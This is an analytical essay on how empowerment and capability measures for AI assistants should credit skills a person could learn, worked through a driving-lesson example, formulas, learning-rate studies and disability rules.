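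Most people who give up learning something aren't like this. Of the twenty-five imagined learners who quit, suppose ten had a panic they couldn't overcome and fifteen wanted their evenings back. The fifteen had the option and decided against it. Their quitting shouldn't count against what they were able to do, just as a person who chooses to fast doesn't lose the capability to eat. The ten should be counted with the people who failed. That leaves sixty successes out of eighty-five, or about 71%, which is a better estimate of what such learners can do than either 60% or 80%.

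The twenty-five are hard to sort. Lehrer needs to make only one choice to take a piece of candy, but a learner has to choose again every week, and many will be somewhere between panicking at the thought of going and simply preferring not to go. One of them might be exhausted after work, dislike being shouted at and stay at home on the fifth wet Tuesday. Even with all the facts, it is hard to say whether she *couldn't* go on or merely *didn't*. Mandelkern and colleagues' condition that an action be practically available identifies the right problem, but, as the encyclopedia points out, they don't give an account of availability that would explain why the candy is available to most people and not to Lehrer.

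### Whether she has to know how to start

A woman stands in front of a locked safe whose combination she doesn't know. She is physically able to make every turn in the combination. Can she open the safe?

She can if it is enough that a successful sequence exists, but that standard is clearly too generous. It implies that she can also phone any stranger whose number she doesn't have, since her finger can press every digit. It also implies that Mara can drive this afternoon without a single lesson, because some series of movements of her hands and feet would take a car to the city, and she may well be strong enough to make each of them. Anthony Kenny's example of a pack of cards, also in the encyclopedia, shows the same mistake. He can pick out a card that is either black or red, but he can't pick out a red one on request, even though there are red cards within his reach.

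A stricter reading requires her to know *which* sequence works. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

$$\exists c\; \text{Knows}(c \text{ opens the safe}) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \text{Knows}(\exists c\;\; c \text{ opens the safe})$$

On the stricter reading, the woman can open the safe now only if there is a particular combination $c$ that she knows will open it. She knows only that some combination will, so on this reading she can't.

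She may still be able to open it later. If the combination consists of three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possibilities, and trying them all at ten seconds each would take about 116 days without a break. She doesn't know the combination, but she knows a procedure that will find it, and with enough helpers to take shifts at the dial, she could have it open in that time. In Moore's (1990) logical account of what an agent needs to know in order to act, an agent that doesn't know how to reach a goal can take some actions to find out.

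Learning a skill depends on this kind of plan. To count as able to learn to drive, Mara needs to know only how to begin, or how to find out. She doesn't need to know how to drive already, or to know in January what her instructor will teach her in March. If she has never heard of the driving school in the next valley but would think to search for one, she has a plan whose first step is the search.

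The harder case is someone who has no such plan. Suppose Mara believes that nobody can start driving at her age, so she never thinks to look for lessons. Lessons would work for her as well as for anyone. But if an option is something she can bring about by choosing to, it is doubtful that she has this one, since she doesn't know of any choice that would lead to it. Other people may still reasonably say that she could learn to drive, because they know about the school.

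## How a formula for empowerment includes or misses an unlearned skill

Lewis could say both that he can speak Finnish and that he can't, but anyone who computes empowerment has to settle on one number. That number comes from a model of the person's world, which lists its possible states, the actions the person can take, and the chance of each next state after each action. Whoever builds the model decides whether Mara's driving lessons are among the actions and whether they change anything, often while thinking about something else, such as how to keep the computation short.

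Three kinds of model produce different results for Mara. A fixed-skill model holds her skills constant. A learning model includes her skill in the state, where practice can raise it. An ideal-actor model counts any sequence of actions open to her, whether or not she could find or perform it.

### Skills that never change

Suppose each step is a week, and Mara can end it in any of four places: at home, in the garden, at the neighbour's or at the shop. Her empowerment over one week, measured as channel capacity, is then $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a model where her skills are fixed, her empowerment over a year is also 2 bits, because every sequence of fifty-two actions ends in one of the same four places. Adding "take a lesson" to her actions makes no difference if the state doesn't include skill, because a lesson then leads to the same state as staying at home.

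*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, using a model in which the person's skills are fixed. In one experiment, a simulated person in a grid tries to reach a goal but is too weak to move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. It assumes only that the person can step into any free square next to them. When the person started in the centre with a block on each side, an assistant that inferred the goal from a large set of candidates succeeded in 50% of trials. It failed when it moved a block on top of the goal. The assistant that increased empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the person took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.27 in the successful trials with goal inference.

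The assumption suits a grid in which nobody gets stronger. It also means the assistant could never raise the person's empowerment by helping them learn to shift the blocks. Du and colleagues don't discuss teaching, but they describe a similar case in which a person faces a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person, and their method favours clearing the path so that the person gets through on their own.

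In the second experiment, people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, a game most players find extremely hard. Channel capacity would have taken too long to compute, so the researchers simulated random control inputs from the craft's current state and measured how widely the results varied. This calculation doesn't take the pilot's skill into account, so for any given state, a beginner and an expert get the same figure, and practice can't raise it.

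### When practice counts

Now let the state include the number of lessons Mara has taken, and give her two more actions. She can take a lesson, which uses up the week and leaves her at home, or she can try to drive to the city. Assume for now that twenty lessons are certain to make her a driver and that any earlier attempt to drive leaves her at home. At a horizon of twenty weeks, she can still reach only four places. At twenty-one weeks, she can take all the lessons and then drive to the city, a fifth place, which raises her empowerment to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits.

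The increase occurs only if Mara can choose to practice, the state records the effect of that practice, and the horizon is longer than the time she needs to learn. Otherwise, her empowerment remains 2 bits.

A model can include learning without making it the learner's option. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a model of workers whose firm uses AI, skill grows when a worker stays involved in a task and erodes when the worker relies passively on the AI. But the firm decides how involved the worker is, so only the firm has an action that raises the worker's skill. The model also assumes that skill stays fixed for workers who are already at least as good as the AI.

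*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) lets the worker choose whether to do each task or delegate it to an AI. The model's state consists of the worker's skill (low or high) and the type of the current task (training, repeat or novel). A low-skilled worker has a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled after doing a training task, 20% after a novel task and 5% after a repeat task. A low-skilled worker who delegates a repeat or novel task stays low-skilled. A highly skilled worker who does a repeat task has a 3% chance of falling back to low skill.

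With these numbers, the result depends on the horizon, meaning how many tasks ahead we measure. Suppose every task is a repeat and we measure only the worker's influence over their own skill level. The choice between doing one task and delegating it gives the worker about 0.03 bits of influence. The choice between doing twenty in a row and delegating all twenty gives about 0.33 bits, because doing them gives the worker a 51% chance of ending with high skill. A measure with a one-task horizon therefore barely captures the worker's ability to learn.

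### Why the horizon is often too short

Researchers often keep the horizon short because longer ones require too much computation. If Mara can choose among six actions each week, she has $6^{21}$ possible sequences over twenty-one weeks, or about 22 quadrillion. Salge and colleagues warn that this exponential growth soon makes the calculation infeasible, especially when actions have uncertain results. They also describe an agent in a grid with a box it can push. If the agent can't reach the box within the horizon, the box adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. A one-month horizon is likewise too short for Mara to get her licence.

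Shortcuts for estimating empowerment over longer horizons can still miss skills that take practice. In the grid experiment, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and counting the different states they ended in. If Mara picked her weekly actions at random, her chance of starting with twenty lessons in a row would be about one in 3.7 quadrillion. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss her route to the city, even though the exact formula counts it.

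Salge and colleagues describe another method, which builds long action sequences from short ones. When several short sequences lead to the same state, it keeps only one. If the method compares states only by location, it treats five weeks of lessons the same as five weeks at home, and may discard the lessons before the new skill makes any other place reachable.

A very long horizon has the opposite fault. Salge and colleagues point out that once an agent can reach every square of a maze within the horizon, its empowerment is the same wherever it stands. Similarly, with a horizon of twenty-one weeks, Mara's empowerment is 2.32 bits whether or not she already has a licence. Her driving now counts in full, although it didn't count at all when the horizon was one week shorter.

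Restoring the 80% chance of passing makes the jump smaller. If failure leaves her at home, her channel capacity at twenty-one weeks is about 2.18 bits. But the formula still doesn't account for delay within the horizon, so a skill that takes one week to learn counts as much as one that takes twenty if the chance of success is the same.

### What the measurer reads at the end

Suppose the measurer now records how many lessons Mara has taken as well as where she ends up. After ten weeks she could be in any of the four places with zero to nine lessons taken, or at home with ten. That makes 41 outcomes, or about 5.36 bits, although she still can't drive anywhere. Most of those bits come from differences in the number of lessons, such as stopping after three instead of four. A modeller who wants practice to count only for what it lets Mara do should include skill in the state but not in what is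 measured at the end.

Standard calculations also fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Researchers call this open-loop empowerment. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions can respond to what has happened so far. An open-loop plan can't have Mara retake the test only if she fails it. Salge and colleagues expect feedback to make little difference in most cases, though they cite work by Capdepuy in which it increased empowerment. Learning is probably an exception, because much of a driving lesson consists of making mistakes and correcting them. An open-loop plan allows for this correction if a whole lesson counts as one action, but not if each movement of the hands and feet is a separate action.

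### Every possible sequence of movements

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment by imagining an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions of a given length. The maximum in their formula depends on this, since it uses the mix of actions with the most influence over the result, whether or not the agent would ever choose those actions or know which ones to choose. This ideal-actor assumption has been part of empowerment from the start.

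The assumption causes little error when the actions are walking to the shop or weeding the garden, but a lot when they are small movements of a steering wheel and pedals. Some sequence of those movements would take a car to the city, so the formula gives Mara 2.32 bits of empowerment before her first driving lesson. Lessons can't raise that figure, because it already includes the skill they would teach.

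An ideal actor can also do things that nobody could do except by luck. Treated as an ideal actor, Mara can solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube blindfolded without ever having looked at it, because any cube is at most twenty moves from being solved. She can also open a safe without knowing the combination, and play a Chopin étude because she can press each key.

A modeller can correct part of this by making a beginner's movements imprecise and letting practice steady them. The state then includes skill again, and the result is a learning model. But steadier movements won't help Mara open the safe, because she doesn't know the combination.

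For Mara as she is today, with no licence and no lift, channel capacity in bits comes out as follows:

| Model | Horizon of 1 week | Horizon of 21 weeks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed-skill | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Learning, certain to pass | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| Learning, 80% chance of passing | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Ideal actor choosing single movements | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The rows for learning still contain a weaker form of the ideal-actor assumption, which is that Mara could complete twenty weeks of lessons. If she panics behind the wheel or has never heard of the driving school, the modeller has to add that separately.

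### Counting what people actually do

In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* removed the maximum. It defined effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence later states given how the person and the assistant actually behave:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, their rules for choosing actions. The human's action at step $t$ is $a_t$, the state at that step is $s_t$, and the state a random number of steps later is $s^+$. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

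If Mara is certain to spend every morning in the garden, her actions carry no information about what happens later, so her effective empowerment is zero, even though her channel capacity is still 2 bits.

The same applies to lessons. Suppose that enrolling is certain to lead to a licence, and that the only outcome we consider is whether Mara has one a year from now. If she is equally likely to enrol or not, her choice carries 1 bit. If she has a 10% chance of enrolling, it carries 0.47 bits, and if she is certain not to enrol, it carries none. Her channel capacity for this choice is 1 bit in all three cases.

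Effective empowerment is practical because an assistant can estimate it by watching what people do. But the assistant has no recordings of the more capable people they might become, so it can easily miss unlearned skills. In one of the paper's tests, the assistant helped a simulated cook in the video game *Overcooked*. Earlier researchers had trained the cook to imitate human play. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random. The assistant therefore suited a cook with those habits, but the scores don't measure whether a person would have learned to cook faster.

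The paper also proves a connection between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. For a discount factor close enough to 1, it shows that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the average reward the person obtains across many possible goals, $\beta$ describes how reliably they choose good actions, and $e$ is the usual mathematical constant. Higher effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward.

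The proof assumes that the person and the assistant can behave in some way that gives each state a nonzero chance of eventually being reached. This is a much looser standard for what counts as reachable than the measure uses. Under the assumption, Mara can reach a state in which she drives, and another in which she speaks Finnish, however long either takes. If the state also records whether her neighbour has a licence, the assumption is false, because his eyesight prevents him from getting one whatever he and the assistant do. If Mara never practises, the measure includes nothing for driving, even though the proof assumes that she could reach a state in which she drives.

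Later work separates the two quantities. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the maximum a person or machine could achieve from a state "potential empowerment", and uses "effective" for the influence of a particular collection of policies, which it calls "skills". In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues use "skills" in a similar way and train AI agents to seek states from which they can execute many of them. They stress that learning skills is not the same as empowerment. An agent needs some skills before it can look for places where many of them work. A count of the skills Mara can already execute would favour moving her to a village with a bus, but it would leave out driving until she had learned it.

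### How likely she is to reach a goal

The formulas of Heitzig and Potham take the person's behaviour as an input. They need a human policy model, which is the assistant's model of what a person would do in each situation if they had a given goal. A goal is simply a set of states, such as all the states in which Mara is in the city. For each goal $g$ and current state $s$, they define a goal-attainment capability $C$:

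$$C^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the person has attained } g\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if everything ends without } g\\[2pt] \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The last line averages $C$ over the possible next states $s'$, assuming that the person acts as someone with goal $g$ would and accounting for what the assistant and other people are likely to do. It then multiplies the average by the discount factor.

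$C$ is therefore a discounted probability of reaching the goal. For Mara's trip, with a weekly discount factor of 0.99, it equals $0.8 \times 0.99^{20}$, the same 0.65 as before.

Several formulas would satisfy Heitzig and Potham's axioms, and they openly choose the simplest. The axioms require, among other things, that $C$ depend only on the probabilities of what happens and that it be below 1 until the person attains the goal. A more important axiom for learning is that $C$ is zero only when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. Every skill that Mara has some chance of acquiring therefore counts for something in a learning model. The axioms don't determine whether to use that model or a fixed-skill one, in which her driving counts for nothing.

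The assistant's behaviour also affects $C$. If Mara could ask for a lift this afternoon and the assistant would give her one, her $C$ for being in the city is already close to 1, and learning to drive adds almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing for the chance that the assistant fails. The calculations here assume she has no lift.

### Where skill can enter the policy

Heitzig and Potham also sketch a model of imperfect people, in which a person follows habit some of the time and otherwise chooses somewhat randomly, favoring better actions. A rationality parameter sets how strongly they favor them. If one action is sure to reach the goal and the only other is sure to miss it, the person chooses correctly 50% of the time with a parameter of 0, 88% with a parameter of 2, and 98% with a parameter of 4.

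The parameter can depend on the state, so a modeller could let it rise as Mara practises, which would make this a learning model of her judgement. If the parameter is constant for her whole life, her judgement never improves in the model, even if other parts of the model let her pass a driving test. Heitzig and Potham's intuition is that their assistant would teach people useful skills, but the assistant could have an incentive to do so only if some part of the model allowed skill to change.

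At the other extreme, a modeller can assume the person is fully rational. If the state includes a safe's combination, a person following a fully rational policy that depends on the state opens the safe straight away, so $C$ is close to 1. For someone who can only guess among a million combinations, $C$ is less than one in a million for a single try. The same formula can therefore behave like any of the three models, depending on the policy the modeller supplies.

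### From single goals to power

To measure a person's power as a whole, Heitzig and Potham combine the values of $C$ for all their possible goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) controls how much an uncertain goal counts. They arrive at this form from seven conditions, each of which affects Mara's uncertain trip to the city:

| Condition | What it requires | Effect on the trip |
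|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the values of $C$ matter, not which goals have them | The trip counts the same as any other goal with a $C$ of 0.65 |
| Steady increase | Power rises smoothly whenever any $C$ rises | Every improvement in her chances counts, with no pass mark |
| Independence | A goal with the same $C$ in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher | Her walks to the shop don't affect whether lessons improve her position |
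| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with a $C$ of zero changes nothing | Listing the trip doesn't lower her neighbour's power |
| Reliability preference | Moving some $C$ from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The trip counts for less than 0.65 of a sure goal |
| Delay invariance | Multiplying every $C$ by the same factor doesn't change any ranking | Halving the trip's $C$ always divides its contribution by the same number |
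| Additivity | Power adds up across unconnected situations | The total becomes a logarithm, and the trip keeps its share of the sum |

Setting $\zeta$ above 1 reflects the preference for reliability. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. If $\zeta$ were 1, both sums would be 2 and both people would have 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$.

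The conditions don't determine how far above 1 the exponent should be. Heitzig and Potham choose 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. With four possible outcomes, a person who can bring about any one they choose has 2 bits. If dice decide the outcome whatever the person does, each goal has a $C$ of one quarter, and with $\zeta = 2$ the person has $-2$ bits. They interpret this as the person being powerless and nature all-powerful, the mirror image of the first case. Channel capacity gives the person in the dice case zero bits. The symmetry is attractive, but it isn't evidence of how much a 65% chance of acquiring a skill is worth to anybody.

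### Mara's power in bits

Suppose Mara has four goals that she can attain at once, each with a $C$ of 1, and the trip to the city is the fifth. If the modeller ignores driving, her power is 2.00 bits. If the modeller credits it at 0.65, her power is

$$\log_2\left(4 + 0.65^2\right) \approx 2.15 \text{ bits}$$

Once she can drive, she can reach five goals with certainty, which gives 2.32 bits. So at a weekly discount factor of 0.99, she already gets about 46% of the increase that learning to drive would bring, before she has learned. If $\zeta$ were only just above 1, she would get about 68%.

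With a weekly factor of 0.9, the credit nearly vanishes, even though nothing about Mara or the driving school has changed. $C$ falls to about 0.10, its square is less than 0.01, and Mara's power is 2.003 bits. A researcher who picks 0.9 because it is common in software has in effect decided not to count skills that take twenty weeks to learn.

The argument for squaring concerns reliability, but squaring also increases the penalty for delay. If Mara were certain to pass after twenty weeks, her $C$ would be about 0.82, the same as for a goal she had an 82% chance of attaining today, and the formula squares both. Each week of learning therefore reduces the skill's contribution by about 2%, even at a discount factor of 0.99.

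Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple one-step choice, their measure is at least as large as channel capacity if each outcome is a goal, $\zeta$ is 1 and the person is fully rational. If we treat Mara's twenty-one weeks as one choice with no discount, the measure is $\log_2 4.8$, or about 2.26 bits, and channel capacity is 2.18 bits. The measure can fall below channel capacity for people who make mistakes, because mistakes lower $C$ but not channel capacity.

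### She would practise if she wanted to

Mara's 0.65 rests on what she would do *if* the trip to the city were her goal, not on how likely she is to take lessons. Her $C$ would be the same even if she were happy in her garden and had a 1% chance of ever enrolling, but effective empowerment would then give her almost no credit. Heitzig and Potham's measure is closer to Sen's idea that a person can have a capability she never uses.

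This makes it hard to estimate $C$ from what people do. Most adults without a licence won't book a lesson this week, but many of them don't particularly want to drive. A model fitted to their average behaviour would predict that people like Mara don't learn, but $C$ depends on what they would do if they wanted to learn.

Even the records of people who did start lessons have to be interpreted carefully. Of the hundred imagined learners, 60% succeeded, a rate that would give Mara 2.08 bits. But the fifteen who wanted their evenings back had arguably changed their goal, and leaving them out would raise the success rate to 71% and Mara's figure to 2.12 bits.

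Details of the course can matter far more than this. Suppose that every week there is a 10% chance that Mara stays at home out of habit, even though she wants to learn. If she can make up missed lessons, the course takes a little longer and her $C$ drops only from 0.65 to 0.64. If one missed lesson ends the course, her $C$ is 0.08 and her power is barely above 2 bits. A modeller could easily choose between these two rules in a single line of code about timetables.

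Social norms can have a similar effect. Heitzig and Potham's sketch builds them into people's habits and expectations of others. If women in Mara's village rarely drive, a model trained on the village might predict that she would stay at home even if she longed to see the city. The prediction may be right about the effect of pressure from her neighbours. But the other women may simply not want to drive, in which case the model would be treating their habit as a limit on Mara, who does.

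Errors in the other direction would make the assistant look more successful than it is. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. If the assistant came to believe that Mara was certain to pass, her measured power would rise from 2.15 to 2.22 bits without her taking any lessons.

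## How much a learnable skill should count

The driving school could use its records to check two of the numbers behind Mara's credit of 0.65, the twenty weeks and the 80%, but not the discount factor of 0.99 a week.

A survey offers another way to check part of the discount factor. Heitzig and Potham keep $C$ below 1 until a person attains the goal because goals can become irrelevant over time. Mara's sister might move out of the city, for example. If that is the reason for discounting, a factor of 0.99 a week implies that about 41% of goals lapse within a year, and a factor of 0.9 implies that more than 99% do. A researcher could ask people in January what they want and ask them again a year later. The results are very unlikely to support a factor of 0.9. Any discounting beyond the measured rate expresses a preference for having things sooner, and a survey can't settle how strong that preference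 should be.

Dependence on a teacher is also partly a matter of fact. Suppose the valley has only one instructor, and each week there is a 2% chance that he stops teaching and nobody replaces him. The chance that he lasts all twenty weeks is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, which reduces Mara's credit from 0.65 to 0.44. If she could switch to a second instructor with the same odds without losing time, her credit would rise to 0.58. A modeller who only lowered the discount factor to allow for the risk would also get 0.44, but wouldn't see how much a second instructor would add.

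### How long learning takes

The Foreign Service Institute, which teaches languages to American diplomats, has published the average time its students need to reach professional working proficiency. Spanish takes 24 weeks, German 36, Finnish 44 and Japanese 88. Lewis would therefore have needed perhaps 44 weeks of training to be a useful companion in Helsinki.

Those are weeks of full-time study, with about 25 class hours each. Finnish takes 1,100 class hours, so someone with five spare hours a week would need more than four years, even if they forgot nothing between classes. With a discount factor of 0.99 a week and success certain, the credit for Finnish is 0.64 for the full-time student and 0.11 for the part-time student. A measurer therefore needs to know how many hours the skill takes and how many hours the person has.

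The institute's figures are averages. It notes that learning time varies with natural ability, earlier experience of languages and time spent in class, but it doesn't say by how much. Without the spread, an average is little help in estimating one person's chance of meeting a deadline. Suppose learning times for Finnish follow a bell curve around 44 weeks. If the standard deviation is 5 weeks, a student has about a 95% chance of finishing within a year. If it is 15 weeks, the chance is about 70%. But the wider spread gives a better chance of meeting a 36-week deadline, about 30% instead of 5%.

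The students are also unusual, since they are government employees who need the language for their work. And an average time to reach proficiency can't include anyone who never reached it.

A State Department (2004) manual called an individual with a low score on a language aptitude test and no previous success in learning languages "a doubtful prospect". The institute didn't automatically exclude such people, but whoever assigned them had to be prepared to withdraw them if the early part of the course went badly. The first few weeks presumably revealed things that neither the average nor the aptitude test could.

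### How much learners differ

A 2023 study by Koedinger and colleagues suggests that people differ surprisingly little in how fast they improve. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. The data came from 27 sets of records from tutoring software, online courses and educational games, with 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners. For each learner $i$ and skill $k$, the researchers modelled the chance $p$ of a correct first answer after $T$ earlier attempts:

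$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta+\theta_i+\beta_k) + (\delta+\delta_i+\gamma_k)\,T$$

The first bracket is the starting point, which combines a typical value with adjustments for the learner and the skill. The second is the rate of improvement, built the same way. A typical learner began at about 65% correct and needed about 7 attempts to reach 80%. A learner at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Learners at the same percentiles for learning rate needed 8 and 7 attempts.

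*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali of the education company Carnegie Learning, found similar learning rates among more than 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general chemistry, also found that students' starting knowledge varied widely while their learning curves were nearly parallel.

But the estimate of how much learners differ depends heavily on which attempts go into it. Lee and colleagues refitted the model to each learner's first ten attempts at each skill. Across the 20 datasets where they could do this, the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, while the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to someone's first eight attempts is steeper than one fitted to three hundred.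 Tutoring software also tends to move people on once they have mastered a skill, which leaves slower learners with longer records.

This weakens the original finding but doesn't reverse it. With the typical refitted values, the model gives a gap of about four attempts between the slower and faster learners, compared with six or seven between the lower and higher starters. This rough calculation from medians suggests that the starting point still matters more.

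The model also ignores what students learn from instruction before they practise, an objection Skycak raises in *Critique of Paper*. Someone who understands the clutch as soon as the instructor explains it may have the same measured rate as someone who gets nothing from the explanation, even though the first needs far less practice.

Driving also involves movements that people learn without being able to describe them. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments on this kind of learning, in which no participant was consistently better than the others, even though the same people differed clearly in working memory and processing speed. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks they have no feel for driving, although the sample may have missed rare cases of unusual talent or difficulty.

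So finding out whether Mara has ever driven a tractor would probably be more useful for estimating her own chance than testing how quickly she learns. But we can't get the 80% from these studies, because they mostly measure small skills that take a handful of attempts, and slight differences in learning rate could add up over a long course. The learning conditions were also good. In Carnegie Mellon University's *the myth of the fast learner*, Koedinger points out that the students in his data were actively engaged and got immediate feedback. He promises learners equal progress "as long as you stick to it", but a quarter of the imagined driving students did not keep going.

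### When learning costs too much

Suppose Mara would certainly pass her driving test, but the only lessons are in the evening, when she looks after her father, who can't be left alone. We might still hesitate to count driving among her options, but no longer because of the time needed or her chance of success.

In *Disability Among Equals*, Jonathan Wolff (2004) distinguishes formal opportunities from genuine ones. Almost any opportunity requires some action from the person who has it, ranging "from a life's effort to the stretching out of a hand". Wolff thinks a theory of capability is incomplete until it specifies how much effort, cost and risk people may have to accept. On his account, an opportunity is genuine if it is reasonable to expect the person to take the steps it requires, given how those steps would affect the rest of her life and other people.

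His example is an unemployed single mother who turns down a menial, low-paid, full-time job so that she can take her young children to school and look after them in the holidays. She could take the job and pay for food and rent. But many people would say that this would burden her more than supporting her burdens taxpayers. If they are right, she doesn't have a genuine opportunity to support herself through that job, and she should keep her benefits.

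Pursuing an option can also involve risk. Wolff borrows Sen's example of honey gatherers in the Sundarban forest, where tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. They can feed their families only by risking their lives. Giving up a job to study Finnish full-time is a far milder case. It raises the credit for Finnish from 0.11 to 0.64 but may leave the person unable to pay next month's rent.

Wolff's test works well for deciding who owes help to whom, but it is an awkward way to measure what someone can do. "Reasonable" here means what people can justify to one another, so the answer depends on how much the alternative burdens other people. A neighbour who gives up every Saturday to drive Mara to the city can fairly expect her to give up some evenings to learn, but that expectation is harder to justify if a machine can drive her with almost no burden on anybody. Her lessons could then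 be a genuine opportunity in one village and only a formal one in another, even though her evenings, her father and her chance of passing are the same in both.

It seems better to record what Mara would have to give up for the lessons, and to apply the test only when somebody has to decide whether to help. A measurer who includes this in a single weight can't do that, because a credit of 0.3 might mean that Mara would probably fail, or that she would certainly pass but her father would spend his evenings alone.

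### The thirty-day rule

The United States pays disability benefits to people whose impairments prevent them from doing any substantial work, including jobs they have never done. Officials therefore use a cut-off to decide which unlearned jobs a claimant can do. The Social Security Administration's *Skill requirements* classes a job as unskilled if it involves simple duties that a person can learn quickly. For many such jobs, the guide is that a person "can usually learn to do the job in 30 days". If a claimant is fit enough for these jobs, officials can generally count them as work the claimant can do, even before the claimant has learned them.

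A job that takes longer to learn counts as an option for a disability claimant mainly when the claimant already has skills that transfer to it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) gives learning times of one to six months for semi-skilled work and more than six months for skilled work. A skill from an old job is most likely to transfer if the new job needs the same level of skill or less, uses similar tools and machines, and involves similar materials, products or services. Skills from mining, farming and fishing are often too specialised to transfer.

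Whether the rules count a skill someone could learn depends heavily on age. Take two people who can now do only sedentary work and have no skills from previous jobs. One is 30 and can't read. The other is 57 and left school after tenth grade. Only the 57-year-old qualifies for benefits, because the 30-year-old is considered able to adjust to other work with short training and the 57-year-old isn't. From 55, a claimant limited to sedentary work has transferable skills only if the new job would require "very little, if any, vocational adjustment". For claimants who can still do light work, this stricter test starts at 60.

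*Social Security Ruling, SSR 24-1p* (2024), published in the Federal Register, sets out a further rule for people who have spent their lives in one line of work. A claimant qualifies if she is at least 60, has no more than a limited education, has spent 30 years or more in a field that gave her no transferable skills, can no longer do that work because of a severe impairment, and isn't earning a substantial income. The agency describes this as an inability to adjust to other work, which is doubtful if taken literally, since plenty of 60-year-olds could learn a simple job in a month. The rule is easier to defend as a judgement about what is reasonable to ask of someone after thirty years in one field, which is close to Wolff's test.

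For these rules, the agency's main source on how long jobs take to learn is a directory that the Labor Department last updated in 1991. The agency planned to replace it and to change how age and education count, but it abandoned the overhaul in November 2025, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). The rules affect many claimants. In 2022, about 36% of initial denials of disability insurance were based on a finding that the claimant could do some other kind of work.

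### Cut-off or discount

A cut-off suits this programme because it pays nothing for partial disability, so the decision has to be yes or no. An official who credited a claimant with 0.65 of a job would still have to decide whether the claimant qualified. A fixed number of days also helps different officials reach the same decision.

A cut-off loses too much information for someone comparing options. A job that takes 30 days to learn counts fully and one that takes 31 days may count for nothing, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 a week treats them almost the same. A cut-off also fails to register steady progress. If Mara's driving counted once she was within 30 days of finishing the course, her first fifteen lessons would add nothing to her measured options, the sixteenth would add the whole trip, and the last four would add nothing. With the smooth discount, her credit rises a little every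 week, from 0.65 at the start to 0.77 after sixteen lessons.

But small credits can add up to an absurd total. Suppose Mara has four goals she can certainly attain and a thousand remote ones, such as playing the cello or repairing watches, each with a $C$ of 0.1. Heitzig and Potham's formula squares each value, so each remote goal adds only 0.01, but together they add 10, more than the 4 she gets from everything she can do now. Her calculated power rises from 2 bits to about 3.8, mostly because of things she will never have time to learn.

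A minimum weight would fix this example. If the measurer ignored every goal with a $C$ below 0.2, the remote skills would drop out and Mara's driving would stay in. The underlying mistake would remain, because even skills with high values of $C$ may need the same hours.

### Skills that compete for the same hours

Wolff and de-Shalit, in *Disadvantage*, imagine someone who has enough money for a theatre ticket or a good meal, but not both, so listing both among the things she can do would be misleading. Sen's definition allows for this by counting combinations of things a person can do together, but Wolff and de-Shalit worry that this is too complicated for public policy.

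Suppose a person has 1,000 spare hours and is interested in ten skills, each of which takes 500 hours to learn. She is certain to learn any skill she puts the hours into. She can learn any one of the ten, or any of the 45 pairs, but not three. She has $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ possible sets of new skills, including the choice to learn nothing. Without the time limit, she would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

| Spare hours | Skills open to her one at a time | Most she can learn in total | Possible sets of new skills |
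|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 56 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 3 | 176 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

Counting each skill separately gives ten in every row. That is the right answer if she needs only one of them, for instance because any of the ten would get her a job. Counting separately is also right for a question about one particular skill, since with 500 hours or more she can learn Finnish, even if she has to give up other skills to do it. And with 5,000 hours, ten is right because she can learn them all.

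The separate count is misleading if its total is treated as the number of skills a person could end up with. If she has 1,000 hours and can learn only two new skills in that time, crediting her with ten overstates the number fivefold. The count also doesn't show that an extra 500 hours would help her.

Giving each of the ten skills a weight of 0.2 produces the correct total of two, but it misstates how available each skill is to her. She will learn Finnish if she chooses to, while a weight of 0.2 implies that she would have only a 20% chance of succeeding.

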